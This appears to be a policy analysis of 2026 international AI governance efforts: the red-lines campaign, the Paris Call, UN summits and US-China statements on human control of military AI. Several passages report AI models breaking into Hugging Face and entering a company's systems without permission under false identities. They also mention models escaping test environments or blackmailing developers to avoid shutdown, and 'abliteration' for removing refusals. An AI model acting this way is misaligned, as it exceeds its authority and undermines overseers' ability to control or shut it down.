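The campaign's organisers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. They suggested turning the pledges companies made in Seoul into shared thresholds, which governments could then write into regulation and public procurement.

At the summit in India, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that set no limits on what AI may do. It was organised around seven themes, which the hosts called chakras. The themes included skills, scientific research and access to computing power, and the initiatives attached to them were voluntary. The title of CeSIA's newsletter on the summit translates as "Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI". Some companies separately committed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

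The American administration that had refused to sign in Paris signed the Delhi declaration a year later. The declaration required so little that signing it is hard to see as a change of mind about international governance.

The organisers also hoped that a coalition drawn from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme of voluntary guidelines and reporting for AI developers, would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, of which the closest to the campaign's concerns was on children's safety online and included coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This fits the pattern in national law, where governments mostly extend existing prohibitions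 to new tools.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to include all 193 member states. Under the campaign's plan, the Dialogue would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and then publish a list of clear and verifiable red lines in an outcome document. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would help by publishing a brief on which red lines were technically clear.

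The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, both signed the Global Call, which made the panel look like a promising ally. But they deliberately made no policy recommendations in its first report, because they thought recommendations would politicise its role of supplying evidence. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the panel planned further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work, and in November it published one on helping countries build AI capacity. None of these briefs is on red lines. The co-chairs' caution is understandable, since governments would trust the panel less if it seemed to be campaigning.

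The UN's consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with developing and using AI) first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is awkward for the campaign, whose organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator among states. Governments would not necessarily oppose a prohibition, but their ranking suggests that many of them would want something in return for the diplomatic effort.

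The main announcements in Geneva came from António Guterres rather than from governments. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a child safety pledge, a network and a fund for building AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at an expert meeting later that month saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent an official who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year term.

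In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed. Both drew more countries than the safety declaration that France sponsored in November.

### The calls of September 2026

Governments took more notice after that summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude then entered a company's systems without permission and tried to submit malicious code under false identities.

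On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. According to Stanciuc's (2026) *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, he called on the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains to agree on international red lines. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged," he said, "but where is the action?" Türk's office cannot make governments do this, but he was one of the most senior UN officials to take up the campaign's central idea.

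Türk's choice of addressees was sensible, because an agreement among the states that build frontier AI or supply the chips for it would matter much more than one among the other 150 or so. He also offered an informal test, under which AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI's models had already failed this test in July. The test is easy to understand, but it identifies a dangerous model only after the model has misbehaved. It would also need some refinement, because a fairly weak model can escape from a badly built test environment.

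Two weeks later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and called on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

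Under the last phrase, crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting at which governments would decide what to do. This is much weaker than a prohibition, but it might be easier to agree on because governments would not have to give up anything in advance. The wording "explore creating" commits them to almost nothing, and they would still have to agree on where to set the thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had promised to work on this, but nobody has yet produced an agreement.

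The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea were missing from the list at its launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. France, for example, was about to hold its own event on 23 September, when it used its presidency of the Security Council to question Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face about the summer's accidents.

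Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Grand Continent, 2026). He stressed that the accidents had happened even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and said it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every incident. He called the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. His first point is a fair criticism of voluntary commitments, although France next asked the companies for more of them.

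### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which cites the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the September call as groundwork. Its signatories describe their promises under three headings: a common framework for evaluating frontier models, responsibility for everybody involved in AI, and the sharing of information about incidents. The full text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), contains these main commitments:

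| Subject | What the signatories undertook | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | To publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings, and no date |
| Independent testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "As appropriate" and consistent with existing practices |
| Shutdown | Developers will build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
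| Safety standards | To comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on each country having such standards |
| Incidents | To share information on serious incidents and set up early warning | Will only explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels without fear of retaliation | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

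None of these is a prohibition. The shutdown commitment comes closest, because it resembles the campaign's termination principle, but it commits developers to building a shutdown mechanism without specifying when they must use it. Unfortunately, it also covers only operations within a developer's control. That limit is reasonable for models whose weights other people have downloaded, since the developer cannot switch those off. But it would also exclude a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computer, when a shutdown mechanism would matter most.

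The developers also acknowledged the risk from removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but they did not promise to prevent it. The signatories want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights, and several of the companies that signed publish weights as their business.

Still, parts of the Paris Call are useful. If the testing institutes published their results in the same format, disagreements like the one over Astra's cyber capabilities would be easier to understand. The reference to training and internal use also improves on commitments that cover only released products, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Governments can also give whistleblowers a confidential channel without waiting for others to agree.

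The number of signatories depends on the date and the source. The Dutch government listed nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counted six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so the list had apparently grown.

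The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The scientific panel estimates in its report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The governments that signed therefore have direct authority over little of this hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, which partly makes up for this because they account for more frontier development than all nine states on the Dutch list could regulate at home. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment more easily than a government can repeal a law.

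Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call were on the first list of signatories in Paris. Germany, Spain and Australia, for example, had asked for stronger controls in September but were not on it. Some of the missing countries may have signed later. The difference in initial supporters is still odd, since the two declarations had similar aims and came only seven weeks apart. It probably had more to do with who organised them than with any dispute about AI.

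CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call as too weak, even though CeSIA's own campaign asks for a political agreement as a first step. The Paris Call was a political agreement on frontier AI, supported by several governments and leading developers. The simplest explanation is that CeSIA does not consider every political agreement sufficient. According to the summary of Stanciuc's article, the signatories set "no shared risk limits". The Paris Call also has no deadline, no body to monitor compliance and no consequence for a breach.

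Some in the campaign's circle were less dismissive. LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Bengio founded, was among the research groups that supported the Paris Call. The two views are compatible, since a text can be worth supporting and still be far from sufficient. But if a coalition that helped write the demand for red lines cannot agree on whether to welcome such a text, governments may reasonably wonder how much they must do to satisfy the coalition.

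In a video message on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, allAfrica reports. If the European Union adopted this rule, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to comply, whatever the US government's position. This would require legislation and probably cause a trade dispute with the United States. The British government plans a more conventional step, taking international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

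France did consider a different prohibition that week. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported that Macron wanted to ban AI that poses a risk to children. He was responding to the launch of a new charter on safer AI for children, which the French presidency published on 10 November as *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026). Children's safety is politically the easiest of the campaign's six areas. However, a ban on everything that poses a risk to children would be far too broad for a red line, since almost any chatbot poses some risk, so negotiators would have to choose particular products or practices.

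By December, France had turned to other priorities, at least in public. On 2 December the French presidency published another "Paris call", this time for European technological leadership and competitiveness. The same day, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) announced a public-private initiative for research on sovereign AI. A government can pursue both safety and competitiveness, but a country trying to catch up with the leading developers has reason to be wary of limits that might slow its own companies.

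### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. There, Guterres asked governments "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not implement these alone.

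It is unclear how much Guterres expected within the year. In the UN's own account of his remarks to reporters, he called on member states to "begin discussions" on a framework, which is much easier than developing one. Either way, his request did not commit any government and did not include a list of prohibitions. He also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, but separately from the framework.

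The timing is also poor because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Whether anyone pursues the request will depend largely on his successor, whom governments had not yet chosen. Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI to keep control of its world. An AFP report carried by The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for breakthroughs.

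Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most specific proposal. She agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Small states have little influence over how companies train their models, but they can set terms for what they buy, and several could set the same terms together. Such terms would protect them against harm from a supplier's product, but not against a model that reached their banks from elsewhere.

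### Whether governments met the end-of-2026 deadline

As of early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the year, governments have produced neither a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines nor a ministerial statement launching treaty negotiations, the two texts that the organisers of the Global Call hoped for. The signatories of the September call were more senior than the ministers the organisers had asked for, but they did not launch negotiations. Russia's resolution on AI governance, which a General Assembly committee approved in November, is about using civilian AI for development.

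November's decision to have experts draft an instrument on autonomous weapons comes closest to a launch of negotiations, but talks on those weapons began more than ten years before the campaign.

Governments have also not met the deadline in substance by agreeing on clear prohibitions outside these two routes. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance and the 2024 statement by Washington and Beijing that humans should control nuclear weapons both predate the Global Call. The organisers want any future treaty to rest on a list of prohibitions, verification and an independent oversight body. The leaders who signed in September were willing to explore the last two, but no group of governments has started work on the list.

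The deadline was very ambitious. It gave governments 15 months, and the landmine ban took 14 even though its participants already wanted a ban and knew exactly what they were banning. Missing the deadline is therefore not strong evidence that red lines are unattainable. It is stronger evidence against the idea that prohibitions are the easiest thing to agree on, because governments had several chances to decide what a text on frontier AI should contain, and each time they chose testing, standards, transparency and incident reporting. The evidence would be stronger still if governments had rejected a precise list of prohibitions, but there is no sign that anybody proposed one.

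The campaign may have missed its best opportunity because it had no such list. Governments turned existing guidelines into a treaty within five months of Chernobyl, but five months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they have signed only declarations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Chernobyl killed people and spread fallout across Europe. But a government that wanted to respond to the summer's accidents with a red line would have found no agreed wording, partly because the campaign had left the wording to later talks.

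### More numerous, and more specific about procedure

The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Governments | US and China | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Both | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 and the EU | US only | Promise to identify thresholds |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None (20 companies) | American and Chinese companies | No development or deployment if risks stay above a company's own threshold |
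| Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 | Both | None |
| Call for Control, 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | Neither | Possible body to convene states when models cross thresholds |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 on the Dutch list, later reportedly 18 | Neither | Means of shutdown, but no threshold |

The commitments have become more specific about procedure. At Bletchley, governments said they would study the risks. In Paris, they and the companies specified that evaluators should publish results in a standard format, that shutdown mechanisms should work during training, and that whistleblowers should have confidential channels. A journalist could check after a year whether most of these steps had been taken.

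Governments have moved backwards on limits since 2024. In Seoul, ministers promised to identify thresholds, and companies said they would stop if they could not stay below their own. The Paris Call mentions the Seoul commitments with approval but repeats neither promise and does not use the word "threshold". The September call uses the word once, in its proposal for an institution that might eventually convene states.

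The table also suggests that the United States and China sign the same text only when it contains no limits. But there are only two such cases, and the American government changed between them. The Biden administration signed in Seoul, where ministers promised to work on thresholds, and might have signed the Paris Call as well. China's reasons are harder to guess, since it signed at Bletchley but declined to sign in Seoul six months later.

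## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have jointly accepted one limit on AI. At a bilateral meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments want to lead in AI and they disagree about much of what it is for, so their agreement is the best evidence so far that rivals can agree on something AI must never do.

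### The Lima statement

Each government published its own summary of the meeting, but the presidents did not sign anything or issue a joint text. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they "stressed" this need, and the rest of the sentence is identical.

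The American readout added that both leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout left out both points. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both and used "affirmed" instead of "stressed". An omission from a Chinese account therefore doesn't necessarily mean that China denies the point.

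Two separate summaries are very far from a treaty. The International Court of Justice held that the Doha minutes were binding because ministers had signed a list of commitments, but nobody signed anything in Lima. The phrase "affirmed the need" also sounds more like a shared opinion than a promise. The statement might not even count as a non-binding agreement under the International Law Commission's draft definition, which requires a written agreement.

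Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the agreement as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he told reporters, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields, though he did not think either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI.

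A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text, from a meeting in Seoul, that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not explain what had changed. China may have objected to the forum, or to other parts of the Seoul text, rather than to the principle. Another reporter asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, would honour the agreement, and Sullivan said he had no assurances.

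### What the Lima statement leaves out

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Early-warning systems combine satellite and radar data to detect incoming missiles. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack, a president with ten minutes to respond could start a war because of a software error, even with full control of the decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer might find it harder to overrule an AI system that had been right thousands of times.

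The Lima statement also doesn't cover decision support. An AI system could choose the targets, rank the options and predict the enemy's response, while the president picked from its list. The United States had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, it promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons, and "informing" covers decision support.

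The omission is unsurprising, because both militaries have reasons to want AI for these tasks. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack, before the first missile lands. This leaves very little time to check the warning, which makes it more tempting to use faster analysis and to trust the result.

The two governments also did not define "human control" or say how either would show that it was complying. The statement covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states and does not include Russia.

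### From Lima to the Washington summit

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks did not continue under Trump. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the Lima statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

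The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that officials had quietly explored an emergency channel for AI before Trump's state visit to Beijing, because Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had alarmed both governments. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the visit to 13–15 May. The two countries agreed there to a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, but they did not agree on what the guardrails for AI should be.

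Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described the planned talks as the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The US and Chinese teams met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Trump then played down what the summit would achieve. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported the same day that Xi had urged AI safeguards at the White House. Either Trump misstated China's position or the safeguards Xi had in mind were very modest.

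The two governments published their results on 26 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), lists almost identical commitments but calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", the name Trump prefers. The White House said both leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout.

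Neither the dialogue nor the channel prohibits anything, but the channel could still be useful. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network during a test, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The American government would urgently need to know whether this was an accident or an attack, and a prompt call from Beijing could prevent retaliation.

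As Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. To use it well, officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which would give them some practice in writing the shared definitions that any later prohibition would need. But a government might hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its companies' models were.

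### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, on the 19th, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year.

Trump told NBC that the two leaders had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. But he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the agreement has little substance. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI, and would not allow them.

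Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

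These are very different rules. If humans must be involved in *any* military decision, a drone could not choose its target, and the two countries would have accepted much of what supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty were failing to get in Geneva that week. If a human only has to be involved in *launching* a *major* operation, one general could start an invasion and leave every later decision to software. The narrower version is much more plausible, because the United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons at the time.

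Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention minimum guardrails or military decisions.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
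|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | White House readout | Foreign ministry readout and overview |
| Prudent development of military AI (2024) | White House readout | Overview only |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry list |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September 2026) | White House | Ministry's list uses "AI" |
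| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, in an interview | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | Not in Xinhua's report |

After Lima, the ministry's second account included what its first had omitted, so China may yet confirm what Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described. For now, the only evidence for the most ambitious commitment in the table is his television interview. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

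### Why the nuclear limit was easy to accept and is hard to check

Neither president wants AI to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Automating the decision would take away his most important power, and a mistake could destroy his own country. Each also gains from the other's restraint, because a faulty Chinese launch system would endanger Americans however good their own system was. As far as anyone knows, neither country had to dismantle anything or give up a plan. Both resemble state B in the earlier three-state example, in the case where B mainly fears its rival's system and would rather nobody automated than everybody did.

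The limit also does not depend on who is ahead in AI, because an American lead would not make an accidental nuclear war any less disastrous for Americans. The agreement therefore does fairly well on Rawls's test of whether a party would still support an arrangement after becoming much stronger. The main danger, as with B, is that a government comes to fear a surprise attack on its leaders.

Checking compliance would be extremely difficult. A command bunker where officers make the decision looks the same from a satellite as one where software does. Inspectors would have to examine some of the world's most secret computer systems, and anyone who understood them well enough to verify them might also learn how to disable them. A government could change the software after the inspectors left. Even finding an officer at the controls would tell inspectors little, since the officer might approve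 whatever the computer recommends.

A country that broke the agreement by building an automatic system for retaliation might keep it secret, even though such a system deters only enemies who know about it. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system in the 1980s and kept it secret.

The Lima statement's lack of verification matters less than the Biological Weapons Convention's did, because the temptation to cheat is weaker. For the same reason, the statement is a poor model for red lines on things that governments or companies want.

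### Tighter export controls in the same week

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy, with a licence, was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chips and export controls remained among the main disputes after the summit, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

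The same thing had happened in Lima. Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's policy of tightly restricting a small number of technologies, and Sullivan defended it.

A country can consistently agree on a prohibition with a rival while restricting that rival's access to chips. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons requires no chips, so the restrictions don't make this promise any harder to keep. Bessent similarly argued that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

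The controls are a much bigger obstacle to limits on frontier AI. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably suspect that any joint limit on the most capable models was meant to preserve the American lead. American officials could equally suspect that China wanted a limit so that it could catch up. The United States might agree to sell China more chips in return for limits it could verify, but in November it moved in the opposite direction.

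### The Rome Declaration

Some people who find the Lima statement inadequate want a treaty. More than 200 people met at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo from 14 to 16 July 2026. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), the group issued the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, "so that meaningful human control is maintained".

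This would go much further than the Lima statement, because command and control arguably includes the systems that warn and advise leaders, and because a treaty would be legally binding. The participants also wanted governments to resume arms control talks and to prevent fully automated AI self-improvement that nobody could monitor or halt.

But the proposed prohibition is also vaguer. A ban on *reckless* integration implies that some integration is acceptable, and every government will regard its own as careful. "Meaningful human control" would be as hard to define here as it is for autonomous weapons. Negotiators would probably need to go through the uses one by one. For example, they might allow AI to sort satellite images and forbid it to transmit a launch order, but argue for a long time about whether it may estimate the probability that an attack is real.

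No government has to act on the declaration. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called it a "useful starting point" whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. The declaration also does not solve the problem of verification, which the Lima statement has and a treaty would have too.

### A first step, or what both would have done anyway

Sullivan presented the Lima statement as a foundation for further agreements, and some evidence supports this. China accepted in Lima a principle that it had reportedly declined to sign in Seoul. Two years later, a different American president reportedly agreed to a wider version that also covers conventional operations. The September summit also produced working arrangements that might last even if relations between the leaders change. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank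 in Beijing, told the Associated Press that these suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

But it is hard to show that the Lima statement caused any of this. The two governments went 22 months before their next talks devoted to AI, and they seem to have resumed them because of Mythos. Neither government's September text on the dialogue and the incident channel mentions the Lima statement.

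There is stronger evidence that both governments only described what they would have done anyway. The United States had made a broader promise in 2022, and Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk of AI taking control of nuclear weapons. The wider commitment that Bessent reported may also have required little change. A memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 to speed up the military's adoption of AI already required systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability (the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A military that follows this policy would presumably keep a human involved in launching a major operation, whatever China did.

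The second reading therefore fits the evidence better so far, but it does not rule out the first. The superpowers did not want nuclear weapons in orbit in 1963 either, and their non-binding promise became part of a treaty 39 months later. On the same schedule, a treaty based on the Lima statement would open for signature in February 2028. Such a treaty would make it harder for a later leader to change course, which has some value even if nobody now plans to do so.

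We would still learn little from it about whether the United States and China would accept a limit on something they want. Bessent's broader version, with humans involved in any military decision, would be such a limit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put one of Bessent's versions in writing.

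## How a political agreement could become a treaty

If Trump and Xi put a rule on military AI in writing, it would be another political agreement. To turn that rule or a longer list of red lines into binding law, governments would have to agree on a mandate to negotiate, choose a forum, draft a treaty, adopt it, ratify it and wait for it to enter into force. They can get stuck at any step, and AI makes several steps harder than usual.

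### The steps after a declaration

A mandate sets out what diplomats will negotiate, by when, and whether the result will be binding. The November talks on autonomous weapons showed how hard governments will fight over a single word such as "negotiate". A mandate for AI would also have to specify the prohibitions, or governments could spend years arguing about which ones to include, as they did with human cloning.

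The forum matters mainly because of its voting rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority five days later. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states voting unless it chooses another rule. A new conference on AI would therefore not have to give every government a veto, although the United States and China might refuse to attend without one.

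An existing political agreement helps most when states are drafting the treaty, as the nuclear accident guidelines did after Chernobyl. An AI treaty would need short prohibitions and long technical annexes with definitions and tests. Few foreign ministries could write the annexes without help from AI companies, which would also know best where a definition left loopholes they could use.

A country with frontier AI developers would need to ratify the treaty and have domestic laws that let officials inspect data centres, test unreleased models and stop a training run.

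The drafters decide how many ratifications bring the treaty into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and 30 years later it is still not in force. Either country could hold up an AI treaty indefinitely if the treaty named both. But a treaty that needed ratification by any 20 states could enter into force without covering any frontier developers. As a compromise, bans on uses could take effect early, and limits on frontier developers only after both countries had ratified.

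### Three routes to negotiations

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines named a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations as one route to a treaty. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States and China could vote against the resolution but not stop it. However, inviting negotiations is weaker than convening them. The Irish resolution of 1961 on nuclear weapons invited negotiations, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature more than six years later.

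The Assembly can also set a date and venue for negotiations itself. It did so in December 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was ready for signature nine months later. It did so again in December 2017 for the High Seas Treaty on marine conservation, which took almost six years. The nuclear ban was quick largely because the countries with nuclear weapons did not take part.

The campaign's other route is a ministerial statement by willing states, which nobody outside the group could block. A similar approach worked quickly for landmines and cluster munitions. But a coalition without the United States and China could not regulate how companies in those countries train their models.

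Such a coalition might still have some leverage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could make these supplies conditional on respect for the red lines. This would be drastic, and the United States could retaliate.

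*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* mentions a third possibility, a framework convention that leaves the prohibitions to later protocols. The ozone convention of 1985, for example, led to the Montreal Protocol within 30 months. The United States and China might join such a treaty because, like the Bletchley and Delhi declarations, it would require so little of them. A standing conference of the parties could then start work on a protocol without waiting for a new forum.

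The climate convention of 1992 is a less encouraging precedent. The United States never ratified the convention's first protocol with binding targets, and China had no targets under it. The convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons is also a framework with protocols, but this structure has not helped them overcome the consensus rule.

Finke argues that governments had time to begin with research on ozone depletion because it was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. Finke would therefore put restrictions in the first stage and the conditions for relaxing them in the second. This makes sense for frontier AI, but a framework convention is easy to sign because it leaves restrictions for later, and Finke's approach gives up that advantage.

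| Route | Who could block it | Without the United States or China | Time to signature in earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
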